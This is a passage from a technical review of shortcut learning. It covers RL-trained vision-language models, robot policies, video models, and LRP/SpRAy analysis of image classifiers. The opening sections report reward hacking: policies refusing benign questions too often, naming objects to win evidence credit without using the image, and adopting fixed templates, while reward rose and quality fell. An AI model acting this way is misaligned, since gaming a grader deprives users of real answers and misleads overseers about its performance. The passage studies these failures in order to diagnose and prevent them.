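R1 also ignores an answer's content, apart from refusal phrases and heavy repetition, and subtracts 0.01 points per word. On a benign question, any six-word answer without these earns 1.54 points (including a small bonus for exceeding five words), while a careful 100-word answer earns 0.6. Even small differences in length can have a large effect because training divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses answer a benign question, four in 60 words and four in 100. The shorter answers earn 1.0 point each and the longer ones 0.6, which gives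 them advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if four responses had answered and four had wrongly refused. R1 can therefore push a policy towards short, empty answers as well as refusals.

The oracle's instructions cover both kinds of response, counting needless refusals, short templates and generic replies as hacking. They don't list invented visual evidence, and the oracle doesn't receive the grader's score. The hacking rate therefore measures how often certain kinds of bad response occur, including some that the grader may have scored low.

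Yao and colleagues sort the behaviour into three types. In decision hacking, the policy exploits a lopsided reward by refusing too often. In evidence hacking, it mentions objects to get credit for visual evidence without really using the image. In reward-form hacking, it settles on a template regardless of the input.

To provoke reward-form hacking, the researchers built an extreme grader that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses. With GRPO, the oracle classed 48 to 53 per cent of responses as hacking, depending on model size. With RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, the rate was 67 to 68 per cent. Even a policy that always refused would score well below 100 per cent, because refusing a risky question is correct.

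R3 should have discouraged evidence hacking, but its hacking rate is higher than R2's at all four model sizes. R3's evidence score rises with the square root of the share of list entries mentioned, so the first few objects add the most to the score, and a response can name them without saying anything useful about them. The effect is small. The 2.2-point difference at 2B is about seven responses out of 320, which could easily be chance. The difference is more convincing because it has the same sign at every size, although all four sizes used the same questions.

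In a separate experiment on charts, Yao and colleagues checked evidence with a model judge instead of the word list. Adding this check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that a check's reliability matters more than how much information it uses. This is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks as well as different checks. The judge was also the same model as the oracle, so the policy was trained against the model that later evaluated it.

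In another chart experiment, the grader scored only format. The reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Learning a format is harmless in itself, but as the reward rose, the oracle's rating of the responses fell relative to its rating of the SFT model's responses.

### What the newly rewarded failure rate can show

Yao and colleagues' newly rewarded failure rate counts hacking only where the grader prefers the trained model's response to the SFT model's. For the 2B and 32B models, this rate exceeds the overall hacking rate under both R1 and R2. By Bayes' rule, that happens exactly when

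$$P(\text{reward rose} \mid \text{hacking}) > P(\text{reward rose}).$$

Hacking responses were more likely than responses in general to have gained reward. Inherited failures can produce the same result. Suppose the SFT model hacks on 30 of 100 questions. The trained model gives the same 30 bad replies, each one word shorter, and its other 70 replies get slightly longer. Because of the length penalty, R1 scores only the 30 bad replies higher than before. The failure rate is then 100 per cent among newly rewarded replies and 30 per cent overall, although training created no failures. Yao and colleagues do not report the SFT model's hacking rate, which would help to rule this out.

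The measure also doesn't test for dataset cues, because the training and test questions come from the same four public collections. If the risky questions in one collection tended to share a phrase or kind of picture, a policy could use that cue to decide when to refuse, and the cue would work equally well in the test.

The lower hacking rates under R2 at every size are better evidence that the policies exploited R1. The oracle also compared the trained models directly with the SFT models. Training under R1 lowered the average quality score by 0.98 points out of ten at 2B and by 0.64 at 32B. Even at 32B, the trained model's response was worse than the SFT model's on 54.9 per cent of the questions.

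### Dataset shortcuts in robot policies

A robot policy that learns only by imitating demonstrations has no grader to exploit, which makes dataset shortcuts easier to isolate. Many such policies train on Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than one million robot episodes from datasets that separate teams recorded with their own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. In simulation, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke instead, a task found only in another dataset.

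This result shows that the policies ignored the instruction, but with so much training data it is hard to tell which cue they followed. Xing and colleagues therefore built a small dataset with a known cue, using demonstrations from a real robot arm with two cameras. Each camera was always paired with its own object and instruction. They fine-tuned π0, a widely used robot policy, on this dataset. When they swapped the cameras, the policy often performed the task that had been paired with the camera. They then tried two changes to the data.

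| Training data | Degree of shortcut (lower is better) | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

People assessed the degree of shortcut by judging how far the policy performed the wrong task because of the camera view.

Adding the third object worked even though the new demonstrations never show the two original objects from the other camera, so the camera still predicts which of the two original tasks is right. Each camera now appears with two different instructions, so the policy has to read the instruction to know which task to do. Once it does, it can apparently follow the original instructions from either camera. The experiment had no grader, and changing the data removed the behaviour, so the behaviour closely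 fits the definition of a dataset shortcut.

Xing and colleagues also derive how strongly such a cue can predict the task. Let $u$ stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and $v$ for what should not matter, such as the camera view. Suppose the dataset has two equally large parts that share no values of $u$ or $v$, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each part. Their normalised mutual information, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is then

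$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ in both parts. Entropy measures variety in bits: a single fixed value has 0 bits, and four equally likely values have 2. With one task and one view per part, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$, so the view gives the task away completely. With four tasks and four views per part, $C = 8$ and $\bar{I} = 1/3$. The view still reveals which part an episode came from, but four tasks remain possible, and only the instruction or the object's position can settle which one is right.

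Simulated experiments mostly support this. Widening the range of camera views within each part and moving the two ranges closer together both reduced reliance on the shortcut. Policies that had never succeeded with swapped views began to succeed, and they generally stopped using the shortcut before they learned to do the task well. But more variety can also hurt performance. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of views from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own view, one policy's success rate fell to zero. Each view now identified a single task, which made it a more precise cue.

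The same failure occurs on a standard benchmark without a planted cue. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three public robot policies with and without instructions on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They also gave the policies new instructions that were feasible in the familiar scenes.

| Policy | Success, normal instructions | Success, no instructions | New instructions: did the new task | New instructions: did the old training task |
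|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Success without instructions was at most 10.2 per cent on the tasks where the scene is always the same, so on the other tasks the scene must be revealing what to do. The last column, like Gerigk and colleagues' count, shows how often the policy followed the cue.

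The policies may still have failed some tasks because they could not do them, since some of the new instructions named objects they had not seen in fine-tuning. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the training task's object from some scenes and kept the new instructions. Average success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, so the policies could do many of these tasks when the scene did not cue the training task.

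They also reduced the shortcut without retraining the main policy. Their method computes one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one from the camera image alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Setting $\omega$ above 1 gives the instruction more influence than usual. When a separately trained vision-only policy supplied $a_{\text{uncond}}$, π0.5's success on the new tasks rose from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent. But π0.5 still performed the old task in 36.2 per cent of attempts, so the method is no substitute for better data. It also works only if the instruction already has some effect on the policy's actions.

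*LangForce* (2026) reports that some benchmarks depend little on instructions. Across 24 tasks, a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them. The small difference is a fact about the data more than about any one policy, because a policy that is given instructions may still use them.

The cue can also be a word. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the policy GR00T-N1.6 on rearranged scenes, with instructions that identified a target by either position or colour. The policy chose the right target every time when given its position, but only 5 per cent of the time when given its colour. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the policy was choosing the wrong target systematically. The word "red" triggered the movement paired with it in training, such as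 moving down, wherever the red object now was.

### A contested case: shuffled video

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Zekun Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning on questions about videos. The grader gave 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required format. To test whether the model was using the video, Xu asked it 640 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. For roughly the first 16 training steps, the model gave the same answer both times on 75 to 78 per cent of the questions. Within about a dozen more steps, this share rose to 91 per cent. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

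Xu interprets the rise as the model learning a visual shortcut, and tried to prevent it by adding a penalty to the grader:

$$r = 0.9a + 0.1f - \lambda h.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct, $f$ is 1 if the format is right, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$. For well-formatted answers, the formula gives these rewards:

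| Answer to the ordered video | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and changes with shuffling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, and stays the same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With either penalty, a wrong answer earns more than a correct one that survives shuffling. If the model answers the shuffled version correctly with probability $q$, a correct answer to the ordered version earns $1 - \lambda q$ on average. This exceeds the 0.1 for a wrong answer only if

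$$q < \frac{0.9}{\lambda},$$

which means below 90 per cent for $\lambda = 1$ and below 45 per cent for $\lambda = 2$. If one frame is enough to answer the question, a competent model will have a $q$ close to 1, and training will push it away from the right answer.

The penalty did make answers more sensitive to shuffling. The share of unchanged answers settled at 67 per cent with $\lambda = 1$ and 48 per cent with $\lambda = 2$. Accuracy fell as well, from 82 per cent without the penalty to 61 and 55 per cent. Xu also reports how often answers were both correct and unchanged, from which one can work out the other combinations:

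| Share of answers | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and unchanged | 78% | 47% | 38% |
| Correct and changed | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Wrong and unchanged | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong and changed | 5% | 19% | 35% |

Xu argues that the penalty removed accuracy that the shortcut had inflated and left a substantial core of answers that depend on the video. The rise in correct and changed answers, from 4 to 17 per cent, partly supports this. But all changed answers rose by 43 points between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$, and wrong answers accounted for 30 of those points. Even under the strongest penalty, more than two thirds of the correct answers did not change under shuffling. A model that had become generally less reliable would produce much the same pattern.

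The model could therefore exploit the penalty in principle, and the results are consistent with it having done so to some degree. Checking this requires knowing which questions the model stopped answering correctly. If one frame is enough to answer most of them, the penalty taught the model to give wrong answers. A more elaborate exploit would be to change its answer whenever it recognises a shuffled video, which would earn the full reward without using the order of events to answer any question.

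Other attempts to reward the use of images face a similar problem. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a response different probabilities depending on whether they saw the whole image or a copy with many patches masked. This difference has no upper limit, and they warn that a model may "hack" it until performance collapses. They had noticed that overly random outputs were a sign of collapse, so they added a term to limit the randomness.

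Training can avoid rewarding wrong answers. *Video-R1* (2025) gives correct responses a bonus if the model does better on ordered frames than on shuffled ones. If it doesn't, correct responses lose the bonus but keep their ordinary reward, so they still score higher than wrong ones. *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (2026) instead subtracts the score of the model's answer to the shuffled video from each response's reward. This also avoids favouring wrong answers, but its effect is probably weak. It subtracts the same amount from every response to a given question, so their ranking doesn't change, and on average training should favour the same answers as before.

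Xu also varied when the penalty began. With $\lambda = 1$ for 50 steps, starting before the rise brought the share of unchanged answers down to 60 per cent, while starting long afterwards left it at around 78 to 88 per cent. Xu concludes that a shortcut becomes harder to remove once it has formed. A simpler explanation is that most responses are correct and unchanged by the late stage, and the reward formula gives these all 0 when $\lambda = 1$, which leaves many groups with no advantages to learn from. A late penalty might work better if the training data included more questions on which the responses still differed.

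### Whether shuffling should change the answer

For many questions, a model that uses the video should give the same answer when the frames are shuffled, contrary to what the reasoning so far assumes. Xu's test questions come from NExT-QA, a collection of questions about everyday videos. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, sorted 4,996 NExT-QA questions by running two strong models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, under different conditions. Both models answered 34.8 per cent of the questions correctly without any video. They answered another 37.6 per cent correctly both before and after shuffling. A model answered correctly with ordered frames and failed with shuffled ones on only 8.75 per cent of the questions.

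Xu chose questions about the order or progression of events, so more of them should depend on frame order, but shuffled frames can still contain the answer. If one frame shows a full glass and another shows the same glass empty, a viewer can work out that somebody drank from it and put the frames in order. A model that does this is using the video properly, but the test classifies it as ignoring the video.

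Rahman (2026) found in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* that the effect of shuffling depends heavily on the type of question. For released Qwen3-VL models, shuffling lowered accuracy by 37 points on questions about how something changes and by 30 points on questions about order, but changed it by only about one point on questions about actions or speed. These models had not gone through Xu's training, and they were not ignoring the video in general. When Rahman played the frames backwards but kept the models' internal position codes in the forward order, Qwen3-VL-8B reported the reversed direction of movement 65 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

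Rahman also found that sensitivity to shuffling doesn't prove that a model gets the frame order from the pictures. Another video model, Molmo2, gets it mainly from the position codes. Scrambling the codes while leaving the frames in order hurt its performance almost as much as shuffling the frames. If written timestamps move with the frames, a model can also recover the original order by reading them.

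The early rise from about 75 to 91 per cent could therefore have several causes. If the designers want answers that depend on the order of events, Xu's original grader accepts answers they would reject, and the model may have learned to exploit that. If the wording of the questions or a typical object predicts the answer, the model may have learned a dataset shortcut. It may also have become more accurate and confident on questions that don't depend on order. An uncertain model can change its answer after any small disturbance, so training would make its answers more stable even if it used the video as much as before.

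Xu changed the grader but not the mix of questions, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. A run with the original grader and only questions that need the frame order would help. If the share of unchanged answers no longer rose, the mix of questions would be at least part of the cause. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) describes one source of suitable tasks, in which the reward is derived from the video itself. For example, a model can be rewarded for working out the true positions of the frames. The correct answer then depends on the order by construction, and the wording of the question can't reveal it.

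## How relevance propagation and clustering expose shortcuts in image classifiers

Most of the experiments described so far began with a cue the researchers already suspected. Xing and colleagues planted their camera cue, and Xu decided in advance to test the order of video frames. An investigator who doesn't know which cue a model relies on needs a way to find candidates. Researchers developed such a method using image classifiers, which assign labels such as "horse" or "aeroplane" to photographs. These classifiers learn from labelled examples without a grader, so any shortcut comes from the data.

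In the best-known case, a classifier recognised many photographs of horses by a source tag, a small copyright line near the bottom of the picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) calls this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The study used LRP to compute the relevance maps and SpRAy to group them.

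### Dividing a score among the inputs

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for one label, such as "horse", on the image $x$. LRP gives each pixel $p$ a relevance $R_p$, so that

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

Positive relevance marks evidence for the label, and negative relevance marks evidence against it.

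The calculation runs backwards through the network. In the forward direction, a neuron $j$ adds up contributions from the neurons in the layer below. Neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, its activation times the weight of the connection. In the backward direction, $j$ already has a relevance $R_j$, and LRP hands it down in proportion to those contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}}\, R_j.$$

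Neuron $i$ usually feeds several neurons, so its relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from them, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. The procedure starts at the output, where the relevance equals the score, and repeats this step until it reaches the pixels.

Suppose a score of 4 is the sum of 3 from a source tag and 1 from the horse. The tag receives $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 4 = 3$ and the horse receives $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 = 1$. LRP returns the original contributions here because the neuron is the output. In earlier layers, a neuron's relevance also depends on how later layers use it. If this neuron were in an earlier layer and had a relevance of 8, the tag would receive 6 and the horse 2.

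The total stays the same because the shares handed down by each neuron add up to 1:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}} = \sum_j R_j.$$

This holds between every pair of neighbouring layers, so the relevance of the pixels adds up to $f(x)$. In practice this is only approximate, because many neurons also add a constant called a bias, which can absorb some of the relevance.

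A map can preserve the total without being meaningful. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides a score according to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. This rule preserves the total, but whenever the score is positive, every input appears to support the label. The proportional rule avoids this by assigning relevance of the opposite sign to any input whose contribution opposes the neuron's sum.

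### When contributions nearly cancel

The proportional rule becomes unstable when large contributions cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to a neuron with a relevance of 1. Their sum is 1, so they receive 500 and −400 per cent of that relevance, or 5 and −4. If the second contribution changes slightly, to −4.9, and the neuron's relevance stays at 1, the sum falls to 0.1 and the inputs receive 50 and −49. These two inputs could dominate the whole relevance map even though together they barely affect the neuron.

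Bach and colleagues propose two remedies. The $\varepsilon$-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. For a positive sum,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j.$$

The $\alpha\beta$-rule divides the positive contributions $z^+$ and the negative ones $z^-$ separately, so that they can't cancel in the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_h z_{hj}^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_h z_{hj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

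For a neuron with a relevance of 1, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Contributions 5 and −4 | Contributions 5 and −4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5 and −4 | 50 and −49 |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2.5 and −2 | 4.55 and −4.45 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |

The $\varepsilon$-rule keeps the values moderate but loses relevance. In the first case the two inputs receive only 0.5 in total, and in the second only 0.09. The $\alpha\beta$-rule keeps the total at 1, but the investigator has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the inputs would receive 1 and 0, and the map would show no evidence against the label. The choice of rule alone can therefore make two maps of the same prediction look different, so a comparison between models or checkpoints should use the same rule throughout.

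### Relevance and sensitivity

Sensitivity analysis, an older way to make heatmaps, uses the gradient of the score, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. It can rank features differently from LRP. Suppose the tag has an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5, and the horse has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2. The contributions are again 3 and 1, so LRP ranks the tag first. The gradients are the weights, 0.5 and 2, so sensitivity analysis ranks the horse first.

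Both are correct answers to different questions. A small change to the horse would alter the score more than an equal change to the tag, but the tag supplied most of the score that the classifier actually gave. For finding shortcuts, the latter is usually what we want to know. (In one of their Atari experiments, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that gradients peaked around the ball and not on it, since moving the ball there would change the output most.)

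In this small example, the tag's relevance also equals how much the score would drop without the tag. In a deep network the two can differ, because removing the tag can change how the network processes everything else. Measuring the actual change in score requires removing the tag and running the classifier again.

### Following relevance through chosen channels

A map shows which pixels are relevant, but not what the network recognised in them. If the relevance falls on a bird's head, the classifier may have used the colour or shape of the eye, or the stripe beside it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, by Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), extends LRP to distinguish between these possibilities.

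The method relies on channels. Each layer of a typical image network contains many filters, and each filter looks for one kind of pattern across the whole image. Its output is a channel. Concept relevance propagation runs LRP backwards as usual, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of all neurons to zero except those in a selected set of channels $\theta$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[j \in \theta] \cdot R_j(x \mid \theta).$$

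The factor $\mathbf{1}[j \in \theta]$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. The resulting map shows where the selected channels detected their pattern, and the sum of its values shows how much they contributed to the score. A person identifies the pattern by looking at the images in which the channel received the most relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues tried this on VGG-16, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For a picture of a safe, the ordinary map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where a watermark appeared. The most relevant channels in that band responded to white strokes, especially in written characters. The researchers then switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another. The channels had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe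 without them.

They also searched for other labels that used one of these channels, number 361. The channel responded to similar watermarks, many of them hard to see, on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. But it also responded to the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs, which are valid evidence for those labels. Deleting the channel would remove part of the shortcut but could also make the network worse at recognising pumas. Whether using the channel is a shortcut depends on the label and the image.

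### From many maps to a few strategies

One relevance map explains one prediction. If a fifth of the images contain a cue, an investigator who looks at a handful of maps may miss it, and nobody can study thousands of maps with equal care. SpRAy reduces the work by grouping similar maps. It has six steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image with a given label.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance within each cell of a 20-by-20 grid, which leaves 400 numbers per map. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
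3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point and links connect similar maps.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points are connected.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.
6. Assign the maps to clusters and inspect the images and maps in each.

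For the graph, Lapuschkin and colleagues linked each map to its nearest neighbours, about $\log n$ of them for $n$ maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a version that also gives each link a strength. The similarity of two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

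which is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they grow apart. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. Let $S$ be the matrix of all these similarities, $I$ the identity matrix, and $D$ a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $S$. The normalised Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1}S.$$

To see why the eigenvalues of $L$ reveal clusters, give each map $i$ a number $v_i$. The $i$-th entry of $Lv$ is the difference between $v_i$ and the average of all the maps' numbers, weighted by each map's similarity to map $i$. If every map has the same number, all the differences are zero, so 0 is always an eigenvalue. If the graph consists of two unconnected parts, we can give each part a different number and the differences are still zero, so 0 is an eigenvalue twice. Weak links between the parts raise the second eigenvalue slightly above zero.

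Take four maps in two pairs. Each map has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.9 with the other map in its pair and 0.1 with the maps in the other pair:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row adds up to 2.1. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $L$ are:

| Numbers given to the four maps | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
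| 1, 1, 1, 1 | $1 - 2.1/2.1 = 0$ |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | $1 - 1.7/2.1 \approx 0.19$ |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | $1 - 0.1/2.1 \approx 0.95$ |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | $1 - 0.1/2.1 \approx 0.95$ |

The largest jump between eigenvalues is from 0.19 to 0.95. Two eigenvalues come before it, so there are two clusters. The signs in the second row of the table show which maps belong together. If we raise the similarity between the pairs from 0.1 to 0.8, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.91, 0.97 and 0.97. The largest jump now comes after the first eigenvalue, so the method finds one cluster.

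With real maps the clusters usually overlap and the jump is less clear, so an investigator may have to try several numbers of clusters.

### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 labels. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

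Their relevance maps were very different. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while many of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the source tag, which appears on about a fifth of the horse images. SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher vector maps:

- recognising a horse and rider
- recognising a source tag on an upright image
- recognising hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
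- recognising a source tag on a wide image

The tag takes up two clusters because its position on the grid depends on the shape of the image. Since one cue can produce several clusters, the number of clusters is not a count of shortcuts. The same clustering gave only one cluster when run on the photographs themselves, and only one when run on the network's maps. The tag covers few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it can dominate a relevance map.

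Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's score barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse. These edits create a small version of the distribution $D'$, in which the cue no longer predicts the label. They are single examples, but results across the benchmark are consistent with them, since the classifier found a much larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without.

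Comparing success rates in this way would have misleadingly suggested that both classifiers used the hurdles, since both did better on horse pictures that had them. The network's maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees but left out the hurdle. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, a pose that was probably easy for the network to recognise.

SpRAy's result on aeroplanes was new, but its horse result is weaker evidence for the method because the researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual maps.

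### The aeroplane classifier

The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had extended each photograph by copying its edge pixels outwards. For an aeroplane in the sky, this usually added plain blue strips. The gaps between the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" were unusually large, and one of the clusters contained maps with strong relevance along the top and bottom borders. The network had learned to treat a plain border as evidence of an aeroplane. An earlier manual inspection of maps for all 20 labels had missed this.

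Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the idea by making the images square in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, mirroring the edges, cropping, and padding with random noise all lowered the average aeroplane score, and noise lowered it most. Sky-blue padding lowered it much less than padding in random colours. On pictures without aeroplanes, a suitable plain border raised the aeroplane score. The effect was stronger for wide pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for upright ones, which need it at the sides. This matches where the relevance appears in the maps.

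The network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves and used the border only as a supporting cue. The software that prepared the photographs had created the border, so fixing the data would mean changing the padding rather than collecting new pictures.

### Searching all of ImageNet

Looking for eigengaps label by label is practical with 20 labels but tedious with 1,000. In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) therefore computed a separability score for each label. The score is high when the clusters are far apart and the maps within each are close together. They averaged it over clusterings with 2 to 30 clusters and looked most closely at labels with high scores.

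They also tried a distance measure that ignores a pattern's position and rotation. It grouped the maps of great grey owls by the bird's face, for example, wherever the face was. But people found these clusters much harder to interpret, so the researchers returned to comparing maps position by position, which favours cues that stay in one place, such as watermarks and borders.

The search turned up many candidates, including a watermark on garbage trucks, borders on stethoscopes and mountain bikes, and a jigsaw pattern that someone had pasted digitally over ordinary pictures. Pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl, often had rounded corners or showed the same wooden mannequin head. The researchers tested several of these by adding the cue to pictures with other labels and by painting it out of pictures that contained it. The table gives the average change in the probability that the network assigned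 to the label:

| Label and cue | Cue added to other pictures | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle, first pattern | +0.016 | −0.015 |
| Jigsaw puzzle, second pattern | +0.842 | −0.916 |
| Jigsaw puzzle, third pattern | +0.954 | −0.931 |
| Stole, mannequin head | +0.008 | −0.371 |
| Stole, rounded corners | +0.0004 | −0.176 |
| Mountain bike, grey border | +0.0001 | +0.021 |

Two of the jigsaw patterns almost completely determine the prediction. The stole cues have little effect on other pictures but matter on pictures of stoles, probably because they change the prediction only when other evidence already points to a stole. Each removal test used 10 to 44 pictures, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The grey border has no noticeable effect either way, although it forms a distinct cluster and receives relevance. Anders and colleagues suggest that this may be because pictures with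 other labels, such as espresso makers, have similar borders. Without the tests, an investigator might have reported the border as a shortcut.

For the garbage trucks, they ran something close to the data half of the retraining test. Using five labels, they fine-tuned one copy of the network on the original pictures and another on pictures that all carried the garbage-truck watermark, so the watermark no longer predicted the label.

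| Training pictures | Accuracy, ordinary test pictures | Accuracy, watermark on every test picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Watermark on every picture | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The second copy's relevance maps stopped highlighting the watermark and gradually began to highlight the truck's container. The test set had only 250 pictures, so each difference in accuracy amounts to a few pictures. Together with the change in the maps, though, these differences suggest that rebalancing the data removed the shortcut.

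### A person decides what counts as a shortcut

SpRAy groups similar relevance maps without using any information about what the designers wanted, so a distinct cluster is not necessarily a shortcut. Of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, "laptop" had the highest separability score, 4.77 compared with 1.28 for the next label. The cluster behind that score contained computer-generated pictures of laptops in identical poses. Because the network was using the laptops themselves, the cluster may only reflect many near-copies of one picture in the dataset. A cluster of owl faces gives even less reason to suspect a shortcut.

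Whether relying on the hurdles counts as a shortcut depends on the intended objective, as with the yellow gem in Langosco and colleagues' maze. It is a shortcut if the classifier should recognise horses anywhere, but it may be acceptable if the classifier sorts photographs from riding competitions.

People can also misread the maps. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of individual predictions and had to say whether the border had influenced each prediction.

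| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are two other common ways to make heatmaps. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps did little better than guessing, yet they reported the highest confidence, about 77 per cent. Even with the best explanations, participants blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had played no part. They also knew in advance which cue to look for, unlike an investigator inspecting an unfamiliar cluster.

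### Looking for strategies inside the network

Relevance maps of the input are also limited because a cue that moves around the image spreads its relevance over different grid cells, and two cues in the same place, such as an object's colour and texture, produce overlapping relevance. Delzer and Bender point out that one can run SpRAy on relevance from a deeper layer, where different channels may separate such cues.

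Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, also work with a deeper layer, but they search for combinations of neurons instead of clusters of images. Let $a$ be the vector of activations in the layer, and let $c$ hold each active neuron's relevance divided by its activation. For a group of directions $U_k$, called a subspace, the relevance is

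$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c).$$

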